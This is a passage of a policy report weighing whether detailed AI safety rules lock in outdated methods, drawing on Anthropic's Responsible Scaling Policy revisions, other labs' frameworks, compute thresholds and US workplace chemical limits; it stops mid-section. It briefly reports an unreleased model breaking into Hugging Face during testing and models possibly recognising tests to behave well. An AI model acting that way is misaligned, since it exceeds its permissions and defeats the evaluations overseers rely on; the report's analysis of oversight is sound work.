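# Would prescriptive AI regulation lock in outdated safety techniques?

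## The lock-in argument and the kinds of rules it concerns

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that build these models test them for severe risks, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and add safeguards before release. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Companies at first did all this voluntarily, but governments in the European Union and the United States have begun to require parts of it by law. This raises the old regulatory question of whether the law should name the tests and safeguards or state an aim and let the company choose how to meet it.

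Critics of detailed rules fear lock-in, which happens when a rule keeps an older safety method in use after a better one is available. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in its policy proposal *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (7 July 2025) that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It supported a law that would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on how they test for severe risks and what they do about them, and would forbid them from lying about compliance. The law would leave developers free to change the framework's content. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because the rules would bind it, and it changed its position in 2026. The proposal gives no figures for how fast methods age.

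### The four steps of the argument

Even if evaluation methods do go out of date within months, lock-in does not follow at once. The argument needs four steps:

1. The text of the rule falls behind the best available practice.
2. Firms go on using the old method because the rule names it.
3. Compliance work displaces safety judgment.
4. Research into better methods loses its reward.

Each can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence.

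Rule texts become outdated mainly because lawmakers write them around proxies, which are easily measured stand-ins for what they care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, by Winter and Bullock, describes how a change in technology can stop a proxy from tracking its target and leave the rule useless or even harmful. The standard AI example is the compute threshold, the amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a law applies to a model. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order used 10^26. As Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules*, computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for risk. According to *A Moving Target*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, the EU drafters first targeted finished AI products, then added a late provision on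 general-purpose models with a threshold for training computation. Developers soon began to gain capability by using more computation while a model works on an answer, which a count of training computation doesn't include.

Outdated wording in a rule does little harm by itself. A developer can run the old test in an afternoon and spend the rest of the month on a better one. The rule locks in the old method only if it excludes alternatives or gives the developer a reason to stop once it has complied.

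The worry about displaced judgment concerns box-ticking, which means meeting the letter of a rule without doing the safety work it was meant to produce. Schuett and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of specific rules and cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal as a case of a firm gaming one. The law scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, add that required audits and disclosures produce only the appearance of oversight if the government cannot evaluate them. Their example is the US environmental impact statement, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million on average and whose benefits remain poorly documented. But this example fits awkwardly into a case against prescriptive rules, because it suggests that flexible rules can lead to box-ticking too. The law behind these statements requires an agency to analyse and document the effects of its project, which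 is much closer to requiring judgment than to requiring a named method.

As for research, Schuett and colleagues argue that developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and have invented many of the techniques the field uses. OpenAI, for instance, developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. If the law specifies which safety measure a firm must use, the firm gains no legal credit for finding a better one. That is plausible, but a firm may still look for better methods because it wants a cheaper one or fears an accident, and academics do not work for compliance credit.

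### One duty in four styles

How far the lock-in argument applies depends on what the rule fixes. The table illustrates this with four invented versions of a duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities, each written in a different style.

| Style | What the law might say | What can go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive: names the method, design or test | "Before release, the developer must run Protocol B, version 2, and file the score." | The protocol |
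| Performance-based: sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the firm | "Access to the model must not raise a novice's success rate on the listed laboratory tasks by more than five percentage points." | The tasks, the number and the way of measuring |
| Management-based: requires the firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it | "The developer must identify how its model could cause severe harm, write a testing plan, carry it out and keep records." | The firm's plan, which the firm can revise |
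| Principles-based: states a broad duty and leaves its content to judgment | "The developer must take reasonable care to find dangerous capabilities before release." | Very little in the text; its meaning moves with practice |

Scholars do not agree on these labels. Schuett and colleagues use a single spectrum from specific rules to abstract principles, and they note that some writers treat "performance-based" and "management-based" as near synonyms for the abstract end. In their driving example, a limit of 70 miles per hour is a specific rule and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is an abstract principle. The finer division is still useful for analyzing lock-in, because the part that becomes outdated differs from one kind of rule to another.

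The prescriptive version is the most vulnerable to lock-in. A good evaluation depends on elicitation, which means giving a model tools, better prompts or extra training to draw out everything it can do. Elicitation can greatly raise measured capability, and Schuett and colleagues stress that the best approach differs between models. A protocol that suited last year's model may therefore understate what this year's model can do, and a developer who followed it would report a misleadingly low score while fully complying with the law.

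Performance-based rules are the usual remedy. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) reports on a workshop of academic researchers and officials from a dozen US government agencies. Participants agreed that such rules accommodate new technology better than rules that name a design. They also distinguished between loose and tight performance rules. For example, a loose rule may require a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, while a tight rule may require it to keep them at least three feet from the track, which leaves far less room for choice.

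The workshop's more troubling point was that some kinds of performance cannot be measured directly. An inspector can put a monitor on a smokestack and read off the emissions, but the operator of a reactor that has never melted down must predict the rate of meltdowns, often with a computer model. The regulator may insist on approving that model, and would then be prescribing the method of prediction. Dangerous capabilities in AI resemble the reactor more than the smokestack, because a developer cannot wait to count catastrophes and must infer the danger from an evaluation. A performance-based rule for AI therefore depends on an evaluation, whether or not it names one. If the rule names an evaluation, that evaluation will become outdated, and if it doesn't, the developer and the regulator will argue over whose result counts.

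Several participants suggested that performance rules are probably better than design rules in the vast majority of situations, but they and others recognised that little empirical evidence supports this. Coglianese and colleagues also note that requiring a specific design may be better where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well. That exception matters for AI only to the extent that some safeguards work well enough to require.

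Management-based rules avoid the measurement problem by regulating the firm's own process. Their success depends on whether anyone can tell a serious plan from one that exists only on paper, and most of the evidence on that comes from other industries.

### Minimum and exclusive requirements

A second distinction, between minimum and exclusive requirements, applies to all four styles and matters more than any of them in determining whether an old rule does damage. A minimum requirement demands a method but lets the firm add to it or do better. Under an exclusive requirement, only the named method counts as compliance.

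Suppose a 2023 law had required developers to fine-tune their models with RLHF, which Schuett and colleagues use as an example of a specific rule. Much of the work on getting models to refuse harmful requests relied on RLHF. By 2024, they note, research suggested that acting directly on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. If the law were a minimum requirement, a developer could use both techniques, but would still have to run a training step that no longer added much. If it were exclusive, the newer technique would not count towards compliance, and replacing RLHF with it would be an offence.

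An outdated minimum requirement does harm only if it blocks a better method or crowds it out. It blocks the better method when the two cannot be used together, for example if the required training undoes the effect of a newer safeguard. The minimum then works as an exclusive requirement, whatever the drafters intended. It crowds out the better method when it uses up scarce resources, which before a model's release are expert time and calendar days. An hour-long test would not do this, but a six-week laboratory study might take up all the time available for testing. A complaint that a rule is outdated is therefore incomplete without evidence of which one happened.

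Some rules fall between the two types because they formally let a firm choose its method but favour one choice in practice. Coglianese and colleagues describe equivalency clauses, which let a firm depart from the prescribed method if it can demonstrate comparable performance by other means. The prescribed method is then no longer mandatory, but the innovator bears the burden of proof, and a cautious legal department may decide that the old method is less trouble. EU law creates a similar but weaker incentive by presuming that a company complies with the law if it follows an officially recognised technical standard. The company may comply in other ways, but it then does so without that presumption.

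### What rules and principles cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) uses economics to examine when detail in law is worth having. It compares precise rules with what lawyers call standards, meaning broad duties such as reasonable care. Standards in this sense are close to principles-based rules and unrelated to technical standards. Precise rules usually cost more to create, because the lawmaker must work out the right conduct in advance, but they usually cost less to use. Under a standard, each person must work out what the duty requires before acting, and a court or regulator must do the same afterwards.

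A rule costs more to write than a principle but saves money each time somebody applies it, so it pays for itself only if it is used often enough before it has to be rewritten. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs an extra $9 million to write and saves $300,000 per use. It then pays for itself after 30 uses. If the text stays sound for ten years, three uses a year are enough, but if the lawmaker has to rewrite it every year at the same price, it needs 30 uses a year. A speed limit easily recovers its extra cost because it applies to millions of drivers for decades. Frontier AI has few developers and methods that change quickly, and both facts favour principles.

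The sum leaves out the harm that the law exists to prevent, and on that count Kaplow's second point favors rules. People who can easily find out what the law requires are more likely to comply, but a court or regulator may decide what a standard requires only after they have acted. That delay is tolerable for a car accident, since a court can award damages and the next driver can learn from the case, but it is a serious defect when the harm is a catastrophe. A regulator could decide earlier by reviewing each model before release, but the public would then pay for expert judgment every time, which is the cost that rules avoid.

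### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues offer the most developed proposal for handling this trade-off in AI. They recommend that lawmakers start with broad duties, such as reducing risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level, and make the requirements more specific as good practice emerges. As part of the same package, they recommend that regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers interpret the duties, and that governments urgently build the expertise to do so.

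They also don't want every rule to be abstract. They took nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper and asked of each how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour reduces it, and who knows enough to write the requirement. They concluded that duties to report information to government should already be quite specific, because the relevant categories are fairly clear and companies have commercial reasons to keep secrets. They put security measures in the middle and evaluations at the abstract end, even in voluntary technical standards. Anthropic's complaint about ageing methods therefore applies most strongly to evaluations and much less to requirements such as incident reporting.

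Seven assumptions carry the advice:

- Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are immature.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives diverge from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- The companies can cope with legal uncertainty.

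The paper's recommendation would shift towards rules if adequate safety measures existed and lawmakers could describe them, or if academics or other outsiders could innovate about as well as developers. Well-understood risks and well-informed regulators would also favour rules. So would making legal certainty a central aim, which might happen if the law covered many small firms that could not risk guessing what it required.

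Misaligned incentives do not fit this pattern, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. If companies will cut corners, it seems unwise to let them decide what "acceptable risk" means, but the same companies would look for loopholes in a precise rule. If developers turn out to want what the public wants, the law could be even looser.

The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge what they cannot specify. A developer might submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the regulator cannot tell a good safety case from a bad one, developers under a broad duty are in effect regulating themselves, although they still have to file documents. A crude test that any inspector can check might then protect people better, even if the test is two years old.

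### The case against writing AI rules at all

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general law on negligence, fraud, defamation and contract can already deal with AI, and that new statutes tend to do more damage than the technology they address. Part of the argument concerns ossification, a term from US administrative law. Rulemaking, the procedure by which an agency writes or changes binding rules, has come to involve so many required analyses and court challenges that agencies avoid it, so old rules stay on the books. Premature rules may then lock in early designs and protect the established firms that can afford to comply.

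Dickinson, writing with Frazier, extends the point to statutes. Once a law is in force, businesses reorganise around it, people build careers in complying with it, and these groups resist change. Mistakes in a large market's rules can also spread beyond that market. Dickinson and Frazier say that a Californian rule on furniture flammability effectively became a national standard, and that potentially toxic flame retardants spread with it. If legislators insist on acting, the two recommend adding expiry dates, delaying a law's start until an agency can enforce it, and requiring a review of results. They doubt that politicians have the patience for any of this and prefer to leave the matter to the courts.

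This view is closer to that of Schuett and colleagues on the form of the law than its tone suggests, because reasonable care is a principles-based rule. The two sides disagree over whether a regulator should decide what the rule requires before release, or a judge should decide after someone has been harmed. Dickinson and Frazier concede that courts can be slow but argue that slowness may be a virtue when the alternative is to lock in a mistake. This argument is persuasive for defamation by a chatbot, but much less so for a harm on the scale of an epidemic.

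Dickinson's own case study also fits poorly with the lock-in argument. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 targeted hackers by criminalising "unauthorized access" to certain computers. Congress later extended it to almost any machine connected to the internet, and prosecutors and private litigants used its ambiguous wording for purposes far from the original one until courts recently narrowed its interpretation. This failure of technology law came from a broad phrase that was applied to more and more conduct, whereas a more specific statute would have had the opposite fault of being too rigid.

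Leicht takes a position between the camps. He would pass transparency rules now, such as requirements to publish safety protocols and protect whistleblowers, because they would still be useful if the technology changed direction. He doubts that these rules can settle the larger questions. He is equally doubtful of a popular compromise, a law that takes effect only once AI reaches a stated capability, because the trigger would be either so vague that firms couldn't tell whether the law applied to them or so precise that developers could train a model to fall on whichever side of it suited them.

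### The reply from enforcement

Flexible regulation can also fail, because a duty may never become firm enough to enforce. Liu (2026) makes this case in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation. Liu grants that AI legislation can be out of date before it leaves committee, but argues that relying on voluntary measures indefinitely would bring "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability to show for it".

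Two American precedents show that such measures can have very different results. In 2014 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, issued a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. Auditors of federal agencies soon organised their checks around it, and in 2017 the White House gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing it, with their technology budgets at stake. Contractors followed, and several states gave companies whose programmes aligned with such frameworks a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. In 2012 the Obama administration announced a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and said it intended to make it law, but it was never enacted. Both industry and privacy advocates criticised a 2015 draft bill, which never found a sponsor. Liu attributes the difference to leverage, because the White House controlled the agencies' budgets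 but had no such hold over Facebook or Google.

Liu is writing about voluntary measures, but the objection also applies to the binding duties that Schuett and colleagues propose. A binding duty to be safe has little force if nobody can prove a breach, and Schuett and colleagues themselves list difficult verification and costly enforcement among the drawbacks of principles. The objection that a rule will go out of date therefore has to be weighed against the objection that the principle replacing it will be unenforceable.

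### Three questions for any regime

AI laws are too new for us to tell which danger is greater. Older regimes, such as those for workplace chemicals, nuclear reactors, banks and medicines, have lasted long enough for techniques to advance while the rules stayed in place. This report asks three questions about each to test the lock-in argument.

1. Did the text fall behind? A comparison of the rule with the best practice of its day usually gives the answer, provided that the better method was available then and not merely obvious in hindsight.
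2. Did the text keep a better method out of use? Here the difference between minimum and exclusive requirements matters, and so does what firms did where the rule left them free. If they ignored the better method there as well, the cause lies elsewhere.
3. Was safety worse than it would have been without the rule? This is the hardest to answer, because nobody observes the world in which the rule was missing. Dickinson objects to those who measure real markets against an ideal regulator, and the objection holds equally in reverse. The fair comparison for an outdated rule is with what firms would actually have done without it, which may have been the better method, the same old one, or no test at all.

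## How quickly frontier AI safety methods change

Anthropic gave no figures when it argued that evaluation methods go out of date within months, but its own policy documents contain some. Since September 2023 it has published its safety framework as the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a log of the changes in each version. The ninth version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, the number of versions shows how often Anthropic wanted different wording, which is probably more often than the science required.

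### Nine versions of one policy

| Version | Date | Main change | Part affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests and lists of safeguards with general requirements | Methods, thresholds, oversight |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold and splits the AI research threshold in two | Thresholds |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Drops sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Safeguards |
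| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrites the policy and removes the promise to pause | All parts |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Rewords the AI research threshold | Thresholds |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives a company trust a say over outside reviewers | Oversight |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Thresholds |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Rewords the AI research threshold again and adjusts who sees risk reports | Thresholds, oversight |

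The policy went through eight revisions in less than 34 months, about one every four months, but most were small. Only versions 2.0 and 3.0 changed the policy throughout. Version 2.0 came after 13 months and version 3.0 after another 16.

Short edits can be important, though. Version 2.2 amended one footnote, and Anthropic (2026) calls it a minor revision in its record of changes. Yet after the edit, the company's stricter security standard no longer had to protect a model against theft by sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic put that standard into effect the same month. It reasoned that the main danger at the time came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, which does not require stealing the model.

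Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides the best support for the lock-in argument. The first version required staff to run evaluations specified in advance, repeat them every three months, spend 1% of compute on elicitation, and keep a sixfold margin in training scale between the current model and the danger level. Thirteen months later, Anthropic replaced these rules with more general requirements. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, that new research could make a specific method outdated, and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the margin should be. It also lengthened the testing interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to run evaluations frequently when they could have been improving them.

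Here a fixed schedule crowded out better methods by using up the staff time they needed. Anthropic also admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that the delay had improved its elicitation. In the same round, it replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy (a model's ability to carry out long tasks by itself) with tasks it considered stronger. It did this before changing the policy's text, so the outdated wording did not prevent it from using the better test. But Anthropic was judging its own breach, and a company facing a fine might well have run the old tasks on time.

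Anthropic also had more trouble defining dangerous capabilities than choosing methods. Six of the eight revisions in the log changed a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model calls for stronger protections. Five of those six dealt with the same threshold, the point at which AI dangerously accelerates AI research. Version 3.0 defined it as the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and version 3.1 specified the second.

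In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that. Anthropic then decided in Version 3.4 that it would not count if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

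The threshold was still hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the research organisation METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, and a day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The repeated rewording seems to be due more to a concept that nobody had managed to define precisely than to technology outpacing the text, and a statute would have had the same problem from the start.

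### What version 3.0 changed

In the earlier versions, Anthropic promised to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, if a model reached a given capability. In its explanation of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) credits this scheme with some success. To meet the third level, which it put into effect in May 2025, the company built increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content.

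Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy no longer lists required controls for future models, and Anthropic now calls such lists "overly rigid". It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe, which is close to a safety case. The company also began publishing risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

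The most disputed change concerned pausing. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund recall that Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In 2023 the only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any competitor that was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong protections that it has yet to match, though it may also choose to pause at other times.

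Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy. If careful developers stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its evaluations could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and a single company could not implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger expensive measures or a pause. They were critical of the change at first but became more positive, because they think admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow. They still object that Anthropic largely grades its own work, and that a company with a collective action problem ought to push harder for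 regulation.

The lists of controls proved too rigid, as the lock-in argument predicts, but no new technique made the promise to pause obsolete. Keeping it became a competitive disadvantage because other developers had made no equally firm promise. A law that bound every developer would remove that reason for dropping it. So the episode also shows the value of commitments that are hard to revise.

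Anthropic later slowed down without any such commitment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (Slashdot, 2026), which quotes TechCrunch. Both reports drew on *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive opposes a complete halt but calls for legislation that includes testing, outside evaluators and limits on speed.

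### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other leading developers revised their frameworks less often than Anthropic. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and new versions in February and September 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists OpenAI's framework as Version 2 and Google DeepMind's as Version 3.0 in December 2025, when Anthropic was on its fourth version. These companies work on similar models and read the same research, so much of the difference must come from how each one manages its documents.

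A safety framework can become inadequate even if its developer rarely revises it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because the document no longer suited its newest systems. Most of the text still dated from December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI pointed to a test in which an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach Critical, the framework's highest level for cybersecurity.

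OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. It then required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This adds about 20% to the computing cost.

The old framework still set a usable danger level for hacking. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework was less successful at ensuring that the right safeguards were running in time.

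Outsiders often cannot tell whether a revision to a company's safety framework is an improvement. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. The researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and noted that readers can't easily distinguish this from legitimate adaptation without a log of changes. The scores measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

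### How long a test stays useful

Revision dates are only indirect evidence of how quickly methods change, since a policy can change while the tests stay the same. The tests themselves become less informative as models improve. If a model cannot answer basic questions about growing a virus, it is unlikely to be able to coach a novice through the work, and the developer can rule out that danger. Once models answer nearly all the questions correctly, the test is saturated and the developer can no longer use it to rule out the danger. A high score doesn't show that the danger exists either, because laboratory work takes practical skills that a written test does not measure.

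By February 2026 Anthropic's models had passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily. It supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. If a law required a specific quick test, models would soon pass it routinely, while a slow test would produce results about an older model. Those results can still be useful, because if the older model substantially helped novices, its successor probably would too. If the older model did not, the successor might still be dangerous.

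Other examples give a rough idea of the timescale:

- **Autonomy.** Anthropic named its placeholder tasks in September 2023 and had replaced them by October 2024.
- **Automated research.** In March 2025 Anthropic made the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work a separate threshold. By November, when it released Claude Opus 4.5, it was finding the threshold increasingly hard to rule out with confidence. By February 2026 it was relying on judgments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on the risk of sabotage as well.
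- **Biology at OpenAI.** In September 2024 the company rated its o1-preview model a medium risk because it could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. By February 2025, METR notes, OpenAI considered versions of its deep research system without safeguards to be close to meaningfully helping novices.

In these cases, the tests gave clear answers for about five months to a year. The sample is small and mostly from one company, and developers have more reason to write about tests that failed than about tests that still work. Even so, Anthropic's "within months" looks about right for tests of dangerous capabilities.

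Evaluations of behaviour have a different weakness. They put a model in a staged situation, such as an office where it could leak a secret, and the model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among the limitations of its assessment, the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Developers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but a harder staged test may be just as easy to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models' written reasoning has also become a less reliable check on them.

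### What has lasted

The broad categories of safety work have changed much less. In METR's December 2025 survey of twelve companies' frameworks, eleven included measures to secure model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. All twelve included safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. METR had already found measures to secure weights and safeguards for released models in every framework it examined in August 2024.

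Red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is still used, but its methods have changed. Anthropic long paid outside participants to find ways around its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding at least as many internally, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal in October with an automated system. Anthropic compared the system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. A 2023 rule requiring "red-teaming" would cover both approaches, but one requiring human testers would force Anthropic to keep paying for the older approach.

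Incident reporting depends even less on the state of the art, because the reporter only has to describe what happened. It is also useful when evaluations fail. OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and learned from the break-in that its monitoring had a gap.

Outside review has grown stronger. METR had access to extensive non-public data for its November assessment of Anthropic, although Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published review. The same month, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Reviewers can change their methods as the models change, so a rule requiring companies to admit them does not depend on any particular test.

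Stelling and colleagues' scores fit this pattern. A framework combining the best practice of all twelve companies would earn 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that governance can borrow from older industries, while methods of risk analysis for frontier AI are still under development.

### Twelve rules from 2023

These practices may seem durable partly because their names are so broad. A backtest can separate actual durability from the effect of broad wording. In October 2023 the British government published the list of nine safety practices that Schuett and colleagues later used. For each of four of these practices, the table gives a broad goal, a duty that names no method, and a rule that names a leading method of the time. A version counts as sound if a developer who did only what it requires would still achieve its aim about as well as current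 practice allows in December 2026.

| Practice | Broad goal | Duty that names no method | Rule that names a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and red-teaming | "Know a model's dangers before release." **Sound** | "Test for dangerous capabilities as hard as a likely attacker would." **Sound** | "Every three months, run the approved tests, spend 1% of compute on elicitation and keep a sixfold margin." **Outdated** |
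| Weight security | "Keep model weights out of the wrong hands." **Sound** | "Protect weights against the attackers likely to want them." **Sound** | "Require a hardware key and a second person's approval for access." **Outdated** |
| Marking AI-generated content | "Help people recognise AI-generated content." **Sound** | "Mark content so that software can recognise it, as far as techniques allow." **Sound** | "Attach a signed record of origin to every image file." **Outdated** |
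| Misuse monitoring | "Prevent serious harm from the use of models." **Sound** | "Detect and stop dangerous use by customers." **Too narrow** | "Screen every prompt and answer with a text classifier." **Outdated** |

Seven of the twelve pass: all four goals and three of the four duties. None of the rules pass. The evaluation rule, which comes from Anthropic's first policy, lasted the shortest time, as the company abandoned it after 13 months. The access controls are still good practice, and Anthropic's security plans of October 2024 included both. But they would not be enough against the state-backed attackers that Anthropic's current recommendations address, or against an AI system that already works inside the company. A signed record is lost when someone takes a screenshot, and the rule does not cover text. Classifiers remain a central safeguard against dangerous requests, but a filter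 on customers' conversations would have missed a model that misbehaved during internal testing.

The failed duty also covered only misuse by people, a natural focus in 2023, but the Hugging Face break-in involved no customer. A rule that leaves the method open can therefore still become outdated if it is too specific about who might cause the harm.

All four outdated rules would be harmful as exclusive requirements, but three of them would do little damage as minimum requirements. Hardware keys, signed records and text classifiers still help, and a developer can add newer safeguards to them. The evaluation rule is the exception because its three-month schedule took time away from better testing.

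The goals pass easily because an inspector could hardly prove a breach of them. Companies' own frameworks have a similar problem. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They also found that many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. The results also depend on the wording. In 2023, a more cautious drafter might have required monitoring of models as well as customers, and a less cautious one might have required a particular classifier by name.

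### Training compute as a legal threshold

Compute thresholds allow a similar test on numbers that governments adopted. The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

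Developers keep learning to get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed number slowly changes its meaning. Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, in which efficiency triples every year, gives an idea of the effect. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would take 27 times less three years later:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

In Anthropic's example, a model that only just exceeded the American threshold in 2023 would have an equally capable successor in 2026 that fell below even the European one. To keep covering models of the same ability, lawmakers would have had to cut the threshold by a factor of 27. But the example also has developers tripling the computation they use each year, so to keep covering only the largest models, lawmakers would have had to raise it by a factor of 27. Whether an old threshold is now too high or too low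 therefore depends on whether the law is meant to cover a fixed level of danger or the current frontier. The actual growth rates may differ from those in the example, but this holds as long as efficiency and computation both keep growing.

A count of training compute can miss the computation a model uses while answering, as well as later improvements such as better tools. By October 2024, a year after the American order, Anthropic had stopped relying on training scale alone. It accounted for some of these omissions by requiring a new assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which adjusts for efficiency, or six months of accumulated improvements to an existing model.

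Training compute still has practical advantages as a measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it without running the model. A compute threshold remains a reasonable way to decide which developers must carry out evaluations, provided that the regulator can change the threshold and add a dangerous model that falls below it.

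## US workplace chemical limits and the time it takes to change a rule

A government agency cannot rewrite its rules as freely as a company rewrites its safety framework. The limits on chemicals in American workplaces are an extreme case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, adopted most of them in 1971 and has never managed to replace them. These permissible exposure limits set the highest concentration of a substance that the law allows in workplace air, usually as an average over an eight-hour shift. They are performance-based rules, so the numbers became outdated rather than a prescribed method.

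### A list from 1968

The law that created OSHA gave it two years to adopt existing standards without its usual procedures. According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), the agency adopted about 400 limits that the Labor Department had taken from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private scientific association. OSHA added about 25 limits from a national standards body, and later rules brought the total to about 470 substances. The early limits were mostly based on the immediate effects of exposure, not the illnesses that smaller doses can cause over many years. Congress expected OSHA to keep improving them.

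Changing a limit was much harder than adopting one. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out OSHA's attempt to cut the limit for benzene from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. OSHA had shown that benzene causes leukaemia, but not that workers faced a "significant risk" at the existing limit. The Court gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of death as an example of a significant risk, and OSHA has since calculated the risk for each substance it regulates.

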